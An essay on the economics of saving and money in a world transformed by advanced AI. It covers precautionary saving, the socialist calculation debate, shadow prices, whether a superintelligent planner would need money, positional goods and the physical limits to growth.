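Suppose one person is sure to consume 1 unit in the future, while another has an equal chance of consuming 0.5 or 1.5, which gives the same average. With logarithmic utility, the first person's marginal utility, or the value of a little more consumption per unit, is 1. The second person's is 2 in the bad case and about 0.67 in the good case, or 1.33 on average. The uncertainty makes saving a third more valuable because a loss raises marginal utility by more than an equal gain lowers it.

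Leland showed that disliking risk isn't enough to produce this effect. Someone whose marginal utility was 2 − *c*, a straight line, would also dislike risk. But an extra unit would be worth 1.5 to them in the bad case and 0.5 in the good case, which averages 1, so the uncertainty would give them no reason to save more. Marginal utility has to be convex, meaning it falls steeply when people are poor and more gently when they are rich. Miles Kimball named this property "prudence" in 1990.

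Precautionary saving can be added to the Ramsey rule. If *v* is the variance of the yearly growth of consumption, the safe interest rate that a saver needs is roughly

*r* = *δ* + *λ* + *σg* − ½*σ*(*σ* + 1)*v*

In the earlier example, she needed an interest rate of 4 per cent to be willing to save. If her consumption growth now has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, *v* is 0.04, and she is willing to save at a rate of zero.

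Uncertainty about what savings will buy need not make even prudent people save more, as Janiak and Rojas King (2024) show in *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?* With logarithmic utility, a consumer spends a constant fraction of total wealth whatever happens to prices. Suppose she will later live entirely on her savings. If she saves an amount *S* and each unit returns *R*, she will consume *RS*, and an extra unit saved will add *R* × 1/(*RS*) to her utility. This equals 1/*S*, which doesn't depend on the return. A higher return gives her more goods for each unit saved, but it also makes her richer and so less in need of them, and the two effects cancel exactly. She would therefore save the same amount whether the return was 2, 10 or unknown.

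This is the clearest case in which not knowing the future makes no difference, but it's a special one, because most people expect some income besides their savings. For them, the size of the return does matter, as it did in the table. The risk that a claim will be worth nothing matters even to the person who lives on her savings. If she has 1 unit to divide between now and later, she should save half of it when she is sure that others will honour the claim, but only a third when there is an even chance that they will.

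In Menahem Yaari's 1965 analysis, the risk of dying makes a saver without heirs behave as if she were more impatient, but insurance can undo this. Suppose 100 people each put 1 unit into a fund that earns 5 per cent, agree that the survivors will share it, and each have a 2 per cent chance of dying within the year. If two of them die, the other 98 share 105 units and earn about 7.1 per cent. The extra return makes up for the risk of death, so each member can plan as if there were no such risk. Annuities work roughly this way. They could not insure against an AI catastrophe that killed everyone at once, because nobody would be left to share the fund. The risk of human extinction is therefore a stronger reason to spend now than an ordinary risk of death of the same size.

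A saver may also live longer than she planned for. Schrager pointed out that if AI finds a cure for cancer, people will need money for more years of retirement. If a person thinks AI might either kill her at 60 or keep her healthy until 150, the first possibility is a reason to spend now and the second is a reason to save a great deal. Knowing her average life expectancy does little to help her choose.

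### When nobody knows the odds

All of these calculations need probabilities. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know or can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. A house insurer deals with risk, but whether shareholders will have any rights after a singularity is uncertain in Knight's sense.

Keynes made the same distinction in 1937. His examples included the interest rate 20 years ahead and the place of private wealth owners in the social system of 1970. He thought there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability in such matters. "We simply do not know," he wrote. But people still have to act, and he thought they mostly assume the present is a good guide to the future, or copy what everyone else is doing.

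A saver who can't assign probabilities could instead choose whatever she would regret least. In the table, saving a unit needlessly loses her at most the 1 unit of wellbeing she would have got by spending it. Failing to save it could lose her 19 in the future without wages, where it would have brought her 20. This rule favours saving here only because of the futures on her list. If she added one in which a medical treatment bought today keeps her alive until the transition, she might regret saving far more. Somebody who truly knew nothing would have no grounds for leaving out either future.

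Keynes also explained why uncertain people hold liquid assets, meaning money and things they can quickly turn into money. Buying a factory is a bet on a particular future, whereas someone with cash can wait until the future is clearer and then buy whatever turns out to be useful. He thought that holding money calmed people's fears, and that the interest they demanded before giving it up measured how worried they were. People may therefore respond to uncertainty by neither spending nor investing.

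Holding cash is expensive if AI brings large returns. Suppose the saver in the table holds cash that only keeps its purchasing power, so *R* is 1 in every future where others honour her claim. Even with her original probabilities, the total is about 0.47 instead of 2.56. Saving in cash fails the test that saving in a fund passed easily, and she would do better to spend the money. She might still keep some cash for emergencies or to buy shares later, which the table leaves out. Shares in a large fund are fairly liquid too, although they tend to lose value when many people want to sell. Cash is flexible only while sellers accept it, so it doesn't protect her against futures in which money disappears or nobody honours old claims.

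## Would an economy run by AI still need prices and money?

The AI researcher Rudolf Laine expects money to survive even after machines can do all human work, unless a single AI system plans the whole economy. He gives two reasons in an essay mostly about what happens to people once their labour loses its value. Prices carry information between buyers and sellers, so an economy with many separate parties should have them even if no human ever sees one. Output also stays finite however fast production grows, so someone has to decide who gets it.

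A single AI planner would have nobody to send prices to, but it would still have to divide a finite amount of energy. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether a central planner could manage without prices. They had human planners in mind, and some objections to planning without prices depend on that assumption more than others do.

### The argument over socialist planning

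Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, worked in the planning section of the Austro-Hungarian war ministry during the First World War. He came to believe that a peacetime economy could also calculate "in kind", using tables of coal, labour and housing with no common unit of value.

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the economist Ludwig von Mises replied that such tables work only for finished goods. Anyone can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and the choice between wine and oil depends on what people want. The hard part is deciding how to produce them. A planner who needs power could dam a river or extend a coal mine, and each project takes a different mix of steel, machinery, land and years of work. Without a common unit, the planner can't tell which project takes less from the rest of the economy. Market prices provide that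 unit, but a state that owns every mine and machine never trades them, so they have no prices. Mises concluded that rational production would be impossible.

He thought a socialist society would still use money. If the state gave everyone the same coupons, beer drinkers would trade their other drinks for teetotallers' beer, and some form of money would make these trades easier. If people were exchanging one cigar for five cigarettes, the state could not treat a cigar as equal to three cigarettes without cheating whoever received the cigarettes.

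Neurath's method still has defenders. In *Calculation in Kind and Substantive Rationality*, Uebel (2018) accepts that the method fails the sociologist Max Weber's test of formal rationality in a complex industrial economy, but considers it indispensable for assessing alternatives. Mises himself admitted that calculations in money leave out things like the beauty of a waterfall that a new waterworks would spoil.

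In 1936, the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a socialist state could find prices by trial and error. It would start with arbitrary prices, then raise them for goods in shortage and lower them for goods in surplus. He was answering Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who had objected that no planner could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) then shifted the argument from solving the equations to knowing what to put in them. He pointed out that much useful knowledge is local and temporary, such as who has an idle machine or which ship is sailing half empty. No central office ever holds all of it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, manufacturers use less of it, and the makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly any of them know about the mine. They would respond the same way if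 the price had risen because of a new use for tin.

In the same article, Hayek imagined a single mind that had all the data, a case more relevant to AI. He wrote that even this mind would have to attach "a numerical index" to each scarce resource, or else work through the entire economy again after every small change.

### Russia without money, 1918 to 1921

The Bolsheviks came close to testing Mises's argument. Ruziev's *Money in the Early Years of the Soviet Union* describes how they merged the country's banks into one state bank, put a council in charge of distributing industrial goods, and had factories record deliveries to one another in physical units. In January 1920, they closed the state bank, and the finance commissar explained that "finance should not exist in a socialist community". Later that year, the government moved to end charges for post, telephones, water, electricity,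 rail travel and basic rations. By 1921, workers were receiving 93 per cent of their wages in kind.

At the end of 1920, Russian industry was producing about a fifth of what it had produced before the war, and farms almost two thirds. Ruziev argues that the attack on money contributed significantly to the collapse, along with the civil war. It is hard to say how much, because other causes were also at work. According to 1914-1918-online's *War Communism* (2014), the output of the larger factories had already fallen by a third by 1917, and Russia then lost territory containing two fifths of its industrial resources. Money was also losing its value, so barter spread partly out of necessity. Some Bolsheviks then hailed this as the withering away of money under communism.

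The collapse is therefore weak evidence about moneyless planning, and even weaker evidence about planning by a superintelligence, which might have better statistics than the Bolsheviks had. The behaviour of ordinary people is more informative. They kept trading, and the illegal market supplied an estimated 65 to 70 per cent of the food people needed to survive. Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921 and admitted that "the immediate abolition of money is not possible". The next year, a new state bank gained the right to issue a currency backed by gold and foreign money.

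### Prices inside a plan

In 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a booklet on how best to divide limited machines and materials among production processes that could make the same goods. He discovered that the best plan comes with a number for each limited resource, which measures how much one more unit of that resource would improve the result. Kantorovich first called these numbers "resolving multipliers", and Western economists call them shadow prices.

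For example, suppose that a planner has 100 units of energy to divide between heating homes and running computers. Spending *x* units on homes produces 2√*x* of wellbeing, and spending *y* units on computers produces 4√*y*. The square roots mean that each extra unit of energy does less good than the one before. The planner wants to make

2√*x* + 4√*y*

as large as possible, with *x* + *y* = 100. One more unit of energy adds about 1/√*x* if it goes to homes and 2/√*y* if it goes to computers. If one of these were larger, the planner could improve the plan by moving energy to that use. In the best plan they must therefore be equal:

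1/√*x* = 2/√*y*

This makes *y* four times *x*, so homes get 20 units and computers get 80. Another unit of energy would add 1/√20, or about 0.22, units of wellbeing in either use. Total wellbeing accordingly rises from 44.72 with 100 units of energy to 44.94 with 101. The planner has found the shadow price of energy, 0.22 units of wellbeing, without money, a market or an owner.

The planner could also use the price to delegate the decision. Suppose one department runs the homes and another runs the computers, and each understands only its own work. The planner announces a price and tells both to take energy until one more unit would add less wellbeing than the price.

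| Announced price | Homes take | Computers take | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 0.2236 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

At a price of 0.25, 20 units of energy are left over, so the planner lowers the price. At 0.20, the departments ask for more energy than exists, so the planner raises it. This is Lange's trial-and-error method, and no department has to pay anything.

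A planner with good data and a clear goal can therefore calculate prices for machines and materials, so Mises was wrong that only exchange can provide them. Tjalling Koopmans, who shared a Nobel prize with Kantorovich, called this kind of theory "pre-institutional" in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975). It starts from technology and human needs, so it applies to both markets and central plans.

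Abundance lowers shadow prices but doesn't usually reduce them to zero. With 10,000 units of energy instead of 100, the price in the example drops to about 0.022, a tenth of its old level. It would reach zero only if some energy were left over after every use had all it could benefit from. Koopmans gives the general rule that a good has a zero price if the plan uses less of it than is available. Shadow prices will still exist after a singularity wherever something useful remains limited.

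Even if prices survive, private ownership may not. Imagine that the energy goes to two people, Ann and Ben, instead of to homes and computers, and that the planner favours Ben. He gets 80 units and Ann gets 20. If the planner favoured Ann to the same degree, the amounts would be reversed, but the shadow price would still be 0.22, because it measures what another unit is worth to the planner, whoever receives it. In a market, the owner of that unit could sell it for its price, but under the plan nobody is paid for it.

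Soviet economists faced this problem in practice. Kantorovich (1975), in *Mathematics in Economics*, recalled that they were unsure whether land should have a rent when it belonged to the people, or whether an interest rate had "a right to exist". He argued that planners should discount a project's future returns when deciding whether to build it, much as a capitalist firm does. An AI planner might likewise calculate correctly that data centres return 20 per cent a year, even if their former shareholders receive none of that return.

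Koopmans warned that the theory of shadow prices works badly where production becomes cheaper per unit as it grows, and AI is an extreme case. Training a model may cost billions of dollars, while making another copy costs very little. A planner can use a price equal to the cost of one more copy to decide how widely to use the model, but not to judge whether training it was worthwhile.

### Which objections would a superintelligence escape?

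The amount of calculation looks like the least of an AI planner's problems. Almost 30 years after his debate with Hayek and Robbins, Lange wrote that he would now answer, "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He thought the market looked like a computing device from before the electronic age. He was too optimistic. The foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay repeats a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that a complete and consistent plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years, with the help of computers. But computers have become far more than 30,000 times as fast since then. The harder question is whether a planner's ability would grow faster than the economy it had to plan, because that economy would be full of AI systems too.

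Hayek's objection that central planners lack local knowledge is more serious. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this objection by recording know-how that only workers had and by letting a head office process far more information. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. Daron Acemoglu has also suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's critique. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, by Zou, agrees that AI strengthens the case for certain kinds of planning but argues that Hayek's objection still holds.

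Hayek's argument seems most likely to hold where conditions change quickly or distances are long. He thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and a singularity would bring a lot of change. Even a perfect planner would have to wait for news from distant places. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. A planner whose economy had spread that far would have to leave many decisions to its distant parts, and shadow prices would be a compact way to guide them.

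A planner also needs people to tell it the truth. Hayek asked what would stop Lange's factory managers from cheating, and Kantorovich acknowledged that planning depends on giving people a personal interest in reporting correctly. A superintelligence could replace the managers with copies of itself, which might have no reason to lie as long as they kept the same goals. It would still have to learn what humans want, and people will exaggerate their needs if they expect to receive more by doing so. It might do best to let people trade consumer goods and watch what they choose. Humans would then still use money in an otherwise planned economy.

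### One planner or many traders

A singleton is a single decision-maker with effective control of the whole world. If a superintelligent singleton ran the economy, it would need shadow prices but could do without money. If many AI systems with different goals controlled different resources, they would have reason to trade, and a common means of payment would save them the same trouble it saves people.

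One reader of Laine's essay thought a singleton was much more likely, because the first superintelligence would take control before a second could appear. Another reader doubted this, because present AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so several might share influence for a time. Laine also thought it far from clear that a single system would win, and nobody has a reliable way to settle the question.

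The first reader also objected that even if several superintelligences arose together, they might bargain once and then merge into a single agent that pursued a mixture of their goals. Trade would then end, because that agent would have nobody to trade with.

In the theory that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu developed in the 1950s, traders can meet once and sign contracts for every good, at every future date, in every possible circumstance. After that they only have to deliver what they promised, so the economy needs prices on the first day but no money afterward. People can't write such contracts because they can't list everything that might happen. Superintelligences could list far more, but each would also have to anticipate what equally intelligent minds would invent. I expect they would still have something to renegotiate, and therefore some reason to keep trading.

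A merger could also preserve the effects of ownership. Suppose two AI systems each own 50 units of energy. One wants to maximise 2√*x*, the other wants to maximise 4√*y*, and neither cares about the other's goal, so each uses its own 50 units. If they merge and the new agent gives the first goal twice the weight of the second, it will maximise 4√*x* + 4√*y*, which again means spending 50 units on each goal. Nobody owns anything any more, but what the two systems owned before the merger still determines how the energy is used.

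Human savers might hope to have their holdings counted in such a bargain, but they would need either something to bargain with or an AI system that cared about them. The reader who predicted the merger asked why a pact between two superintelligences would protect anyone else, and price theory contains no answer.

### Money as freedom

In Arab News' *Will artificial intelligence kill off money?*, Jean-Pierre Landau, an economist at Sciences Po in Paris, worries that if money disappeared, people would lose the freedom to decide later what to buy and from whom. Keynes also saw this freedom as a reason to hold money. Money might have no role left if machines made every decision, settled their accounts with each other and never defaulted. An AI could compare millions of possible outcomes for the economy and choose the one it preferred, which Landau calls "techno-socialism". He suggests that money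 becoming irrelevant would be the best sign that AI had taken over.

The disappearance of money would be an unreliable sign that AI runs the economy. The Bolsheviks nearly abolished money without AI, and an AI that controlled all production might still let people use money in shops. Landau's machines would also still use some form of money, because they would credit and debit each other's accounts, and those accounts need a unit.

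The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* argues, against predictions like Musk's, that money and prices will stay essential as long as scarcity, trade-offs and uncertainty persist in any domain. This is a good argument for prices but a less conclusive one for money, which also requires separate parties with something to exchange.

### Computing power, electricity and dollars

Some technology executives expect money to change form rather than disappear. Sam Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that he thought computing power would be the currency of the future, and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world. That May, on the *All-In* podcast, he wondered whether governments might provide "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future AI model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate to research.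 Musk has predicted that the currency will be wattage.

A commodity can be valuable without being money. Oil has been vital for a century, and people still pay for it in dollars. Computing power would be an awkward way to store value, because nobody can save an idle hour on a chip for later and computing keeps getting cheaper. If its cost halved every two years, 1,000 units of computing repaid after a 20-year loan would cost about a thousandth as much as the 1,000 units lent. Electricity is more uniform, but it is costly to store, and a unit is worth more on a cold, still evening than at noon on a sunny day.

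People would be more likely to pay each other with claims on future computing or electricity than with the things themselves. Those claims would be only as reliable as the companies or governments that issued them. Their value would also depend on whether people could resell them. Landau recalls that some nineteenth-century employers paid workers in scrip that only the company's own shops accepted. A share of computing power that people could use only on one company's machines would be much like that scrip. If people could sell their shares, as Altman proposed, many would presumably sell them for ordinary money.

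The state also supports ordinary money. Governments usually collect taxes in their own currency, so a company whose AI systems traded only in computing power would still need dollars to pay an American tax bill. Debts create a similar demand, since someone with a dollar mortgage needs dollars every month, whatever their employer or customers prefer to pay in. Central banks make the currency more convenient by limiting how fast it loses value. When prices rise too quickly, they can raise interest rates, which encourages people to hold money and discourages borrowing.

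All three supports depend on choices by the state, and the Bolsheviks removed the most important one when they began collecting taxes in kind. A future government that owned enough robots and data centres could provide its services directly. It might then have less need to tax anyone, and people would have one less reason to want its money.

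## What would money buy if machines made nearly everything?

Money could survive the transition and still be of little use if people already had nearly everything it could buy. In *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?*, Ben Goertzel (2012), an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, suspected that money matters only because material goods are fairly scarce. He expected technologies such as nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, to make economic thinking much less important. He thought that large companies might see this coming and try to prevent the singularity.

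Goods could become almost free without infinite resources. The cost of a chair comes from the materials, energy, machines, design and work that go into it. If machines do the work and build more machines, copying a design costs nothing, and sunlight supplies the energy, very little cost remains. If everything a comfortable household now buys for $100,000 a year became a million times cheaper, it would cost 10 cents a year. Someone with $10,000 could then live comfortably for as long as they liked, and having $10 million instead would make little difference.

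During the Depression, John Maynard Keynes made a milder forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a century. He thought the struggle for subsistence might then be over, or nearly so, if there were no important wars or increase in population. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them superior to others. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, but that the relative ones might be insatiable.

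Incomes in Britain and the United States have since grown about as much as Keynes predicted, despite a world war and a fourfold rise in world population. But he also imagined a 15-hour working week, and The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* puts the average in rich countries at just under 40 hours, down from more than 60 in the late nineteenth century. People with several times the income of 1930 still work for more, which is some evidence against early satiation, though we can infer little from it about people a million times as rich.

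### How far growth could go

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶. The number of doublings *n* between them is given by

2ⁿ = (4 × 10²⁶) / (2 × 10¹³) = 2 × 10¹³

so *n* is about 44. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the Sun's entire output in 44 years, within the lifetime of many people now alive. Slower growth only postpones the limit. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reports a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who found that growth of 2.3 per cent a year would get there in about 1,350 years.

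After that, the economy would have to spread to other stars, and nothing can travel faster than light. In *t* years, it could fill at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years, whose volume grows as *t*³. The radius must increase by 26 per cent for the volume to double. After 100 years of expansion, the next doubling would take 26 years, and after 10,000 years it would take 2,600. Very roughly 10,000 stars lie within 100 light years of us. Most are much dimmer than the Sun, but even if they were all as bright, capturing all their light would bring only about 13 more doublings in a century.

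An economy can also get more out of the same energy, but only up to a point. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that if computer performance kept doubling every two years, it would reach the limits set by the laws of physics within about 250 years.

Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Limits To Growth* (2009). If the economy kept doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. Our galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

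Hanson was arguing with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value rather than matter. Caplan saw no reason growth couldn't continue forever in virtual reality, with each of us presiding over a simulated utopia. In a second Econlib post, he imagined a universe with one inhabitant and an excellent virtual reality machine, where anything this person thought of would happen. He asked why we shouldn't call that standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

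Hanson answered by asking what gambles people would accept. Suppose someone lives at subsistence level and their wellbeing rises with the square root of income. Today's average income is about 20 times subsistence, so a sure jump to it would raise their wellbeing from 1 to about 4.5. A standard of living 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence would raise it to 10⁷⁰. This person should therefore give up the sure jump for a roll of 69 ten-sided dice that wins the higher standard only if every die comes up 1. Hanson thought no human experience could be good enough to justify such a bet.

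The result depends heavily on using square-root utility. With logarithmic utility, the person would take the gamble only if the chance of winning were at least about 1 per cent, which is much less absurd. But Hanson's reason for doubting endless growth also supports Goertzel. If ruling a simulated universe would be only somewhat better than an ordinary good life, a vast fortune can't make its owner much better off.

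Physical limits also allow a great deal of comfort. Shared equally among 8 billion people, the Sun's output would give each of them 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 20 trillion times what the average person uses now. Energy would stay scarce only if some people wanted enormous amounts of it, or if far more people or AI systems had to share it.

In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that once AI systems can copy themselves and pass on their traits, evolution will favour those that copy themselves fastest, so he expects their number to grow. If it doubled every year from 8 billion, then after 44 years an equal share of the Sun's entire output would give each system only as much energy as the average human uses today. Systems that didn't copy themselves would still have to compete for resources with those that did. A single power that controlled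 the world could forbid unlimited copying, but Schwitzgebel guesses that futures without such competition would be unstable, because one fast-growing lineage could restart it.

### Goods that machines can't multiply

Six days after Goertzel's essay, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied with a list of things that would still be worth paying for. Hibbard (2012), in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, named three:

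- "Intelligent matter", which today means human brains. Hibbard expected people to be able to add more of it to their own minds, and thought that some would want an unlimited amount.
- Influence over public policy, such as decisions about how to regulate the motives of powerful AI systems.
- Land on Earth.

He added usable energy, certain chemical elements, and historical objects such as paintings by Vermeer. Energy may not run short until the economy is vastly larger, but Vermeer left only about 35 paintings, and economic growth can't increase that number.

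The economist Fred Hirsch called goods of this sort "positional" in 1976. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes him to mean scarce goods whose supply, at least for some time, is fixed or nearly fixed unless quality falls. Nature limits the supply of fine landscapes, and status symbols lose their appeal when everyone has one. Crowds spoil an undiscovered beach even for visitors who don't care about status. Robots could build a thousand houses beside it, but the buyers would no longer have the uncrowded beach they wanted.

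In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a "plastic" world, where technology can provide almost anything instantly. He makes exceptions for positional goods and control over other people, but Schwitzgebel thinks he understates their importance. The Economist says that if AI makes people rich before they can settle space, housing could absorb much of the new wealth, as it already does in rich countries.

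Getting richer helps people buy such goods only if they get richer relative to others. Suppose a bay has room for 10 houses, and 100 families would each bid everything they have for one. The 10 richest families will get them. If AI makes every family 20 times as rich, the same 10 will get them at 20 times the price. If a saver's fund grows 20-fold while her rivals' wealth grows 100-fold, she can afford only a fifth as much of the bay as before. In the formula for the worth of saving, *R* would be 20 if she wanted robots' products at unchanged prices, but 0.2 if she wanted that bay.

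Fixed supply matters less when there are good substitutes. Someone who enjoys looking at a Vermeer could hang a perfect copy, and a virtual bay might satisfy someone who only wants the view. Neither would satisfy a person who wants the original because others can't have it. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are inherently limited in supply but finds Hirsch "needlessly gloomy" about it. One good reason to be more cheerful is that people can compete in many different contests, so a family that loses the bidding for the bay might still grow the best garden in the village or raise a chess champion.

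Chess became more popular after Deep Blue's win in 1997, and most players would get no satisfaction from buying a title. But money could still decide some contests. Scott Alexander points out in *Book Review*, his essay on *Deep Utopia*, that if everyone has a robot body, the richest player can buy the best one and win. Organisers could require identical bodies, though Alexander doubts that anyone could agree on what counts as an unfair advantage.

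Human time and attention are limited too. A singer who is awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year, and robots can't add to them. An AI imitation might be better company, but fans who want dinner with the real singer will have to outbid each other or hope the singer likes them.

### Is a whole planet better than half of one?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who argues against saving, thinks planets may become as cheap as houses are today. Someone who saves half her income now might have to live in a cheap apartment instead of a nice house. In return, she might later own a whole planet with superintelligent servants instead of half a planet. Kokotajlo says there is "not that much" she could do with the whole planet that she couldn't do with half.

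With logarithmic utility, moving from half a planet to a whole one would add as much wellbeing as moving from $25,000 a year to $50,000, since both are doublings. Kokotajlo's example works only if wellbeing levels off faster than that. It does if *σ* from the Ramsey rule, which sets how fast marginal utility falls, is 2 instead of 1. Utility is then −1/*c*, which stays below zero however much consumption grows.

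If a saver consumes 1 unit today, and will later consume *c* units, then one more unit saved is worth

*R* × *c*^(−*σ*)

compared with spending it now. The table leaves out impatience and the risk of losing the claim.

| How wellbeing rises with consumption | Fund and consumption both grow a millionfold | Fund grows 20-fold, consumption 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| In a straight line (*σ* = 0) | 1,000,000 | 20 |
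| Logarithmically (*σ* = 1) | 1 | 0.02 |
| Levelling off (*σ* = 2) | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |

The saver is rich in both columns, in the middle one because her investments did well and in the right-hand one mainly because society gives everyone plenty. In the right-hand column, saving has done her little good unless each extra unit of consumption adds as much to her wellbeing as the last. The answers differ by factors of up to a trillion, and they depend on how people would feel at levels of consumption nobody has experienced. For houses, meals and holidays, though, it is hard to believe that wellbeing would keep rising at the same rate, because a person can only use so many at once.

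### Longer lives and larger minds

One reader replied to Kokotajlo that owning a whole planet instead of half of one would matter if it let the owner live twice as long. Kokotajlo agreed that the whole planet could then be worth almost twice as much, provided that people valued each extra year about equally and that lifespan depended on money rather than on a right guaranteed by the government.

Extra years of life might well keep their value. Bostrom writes in *Deep Utopia* that the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. But both tea and the energy for a very long life are cheap. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules. If machines could capture all of it, one kilogram would supply a person for about 8,000 years at today's average rate of 2,500 watts. Half of Jupiter, which is mostly hydrogen, would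 last that person far more than a trillion trillion years. Energy would therefore limit the lifespans of ordinary savers only if other buyers drove its price up enormously.

The first effective treatments for ageing could be expensive even if machines made nearly everything. Readsome's *Deep Utopia*, a summary of Bostrom's book, lists costly life extension among the wants that could keep people working after machines have met their basic needs. Suppose a treatment costs $300,000 and a dying saver has $250,000. Another $50,000 would buy decades of life, even though going from $200,000 to $250,000 bought no treatment. If the price halves every year, the saver could afford the treatment in a year but can't wait that long. Wealth could therefore be extremely useful for a short period and then matter much less. Public health insurance would remove much of this reason to save if it covered the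 treatment in time.

Another reader thought that anyone who bought a planet would turn it into computing power and attach it to their own mind, rather than use it as a holiday destination. After AGI, people might spend money on health, energy, a happier temperament or more of the intelligence they now use to earn it. The reader could easily imagine a billionaire today giving up everything for 300 per cent more intelligence and twice as much energy.

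Demand for intelligence could be unlimited, as Hibbard also expected, even if each extra unit were less useful than the last. Chess programs have generally gained a similar number of rating points each time their speed doubled. If enlarged minds worked the same way, their returns would be closer to logarithmic than to linear. Wealth would still be more useful than in Kokotajlo's example, because a person whose wellbeing had otherwise levelled off could keep gaining something from each doubling of their mind.

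The reader also warned that people who enhanced themselves would use their new abilities to get richer and buy further enhancements until nobody else could catch up, and might then crush everyone else. This makes intelligence a positional good with very high stakes. But the warning is a weaker reason for ordinary people to save than it appears, because billionaires would start far ahead of them. If the law restrained the winners, people with slower minds could live safely without competing, and if it didn't, modest savings would offer little protection. The reader's best reply was that the earliest enhancements would be primitive and more like curing diseases, so people would have time to benefit from them before the race became uncontrollable. On this view, too, a moderate sum would be most useful in the years around the transition.

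### Moons, galaxies and rank

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander mocked the fear, common among well-off people in Silicon Valley, that anyone who fails to get rich before the singularity will join a "permanent underclass". He thinks nearly all the possibilities are either annihilation or plenty for everyone, with only a "tiny shoreline" between them where a few oligarchs own everything. Even there, he says, people would be fine, because Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. The worst outcome in that case would be owning a moon made fit to live on in one of Amodei's galaxies.

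Alexander would rather people spent these years doing something worth remembering than trying to end up with a moon 20 per cent bigger than everyone else's. He gives the example of St Veronica, who is still famous for handing Jesus a cloth on his way to the crucifixion, while the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year is forgotten.

A galaxy like ours has at least 100 billion stars, so a tenth of one galaxy would provide more than a star for each person alive today. An owner of many galaxies could make everyone rich by giving away a share too small to notice. But Alexander's argument, like Kokotajlo's, depends on wellbeing levelling off quickly as wealth grows. If utility is logarithmic, a moon 20 per cent bigger would add as much wellbeing as a 20 per cent pay rise does today, which most people would go to some trouble to get.

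His worst case also depends on a gift pledged by one rich man, which doesn't oblige other owners to be generous. People with no wages or savings would have nothing to offer in return. Savings could spare them from relying on generosity, which is a good reason to want a moon of one's own but not a good reason to want a bigger one.

People may care about having less than others even when they have plenty. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a world in which he had 1,000 times as much as now and his loved ones didn't age or die, while other people owned galaxies. He was replying to the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had forecast extreme inequality once machines replace labour. Mowshowitz takes Patel to think it would be wrong for the heirs of Larry Page, a founder of Google, to own galaxies even if everyone else could have $10 million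 a year. That could be unfair, as Patel thinks, without making anyone enjoy their $10 million less.

Mowshowitz also cites a recent review of studies in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor wellbeing or mental health. This is evidence that inequality itself doesn't make people miserable, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to their own rank. One of Goertzel's readers pointed out that the very rich have already escaped scarcity, yet many still pursue wealth and power. They may want higher rank or simply enjoy business, and neither motive would disappear if robots made food and houses cheap.

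Mowshowitz takes the link between wealth and power more seriously. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says rich people have tilted elections, paid bribes for pardons and bought news media. If the richest owners set the rules after the transition, everyone else's comfort would depend on those owners' decisions. Few savers could do much to change that with their own money. The world's wealth is around $500 trillion, so someone with $1 million owns one 500-millionth of it and would need many allies or a cause that few others were paying to influence.

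### Which wants would give savings a use?

Someone with no money can't buy even cheap goods. If a year of comfortable living costs 10 cents and nobody provides it free, the first few dollars of savings could be worth more than anything money buys today. A few thousand dollars more would add almost nothing to that basic security. Savers who worry about this case need only a small amount of some asset that survives the singularity, unless growing numbers of AI systems bid up the price of the land and energy that people live on.

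Early access to new medical treatments is the best reason for most people to want more money. A treatment might cost as much as a house but could add decades of life, and waiting for the price to fall could be fatal. For this purpose, having money available in the first few years of the transition matters more than owning a planet in 2100.

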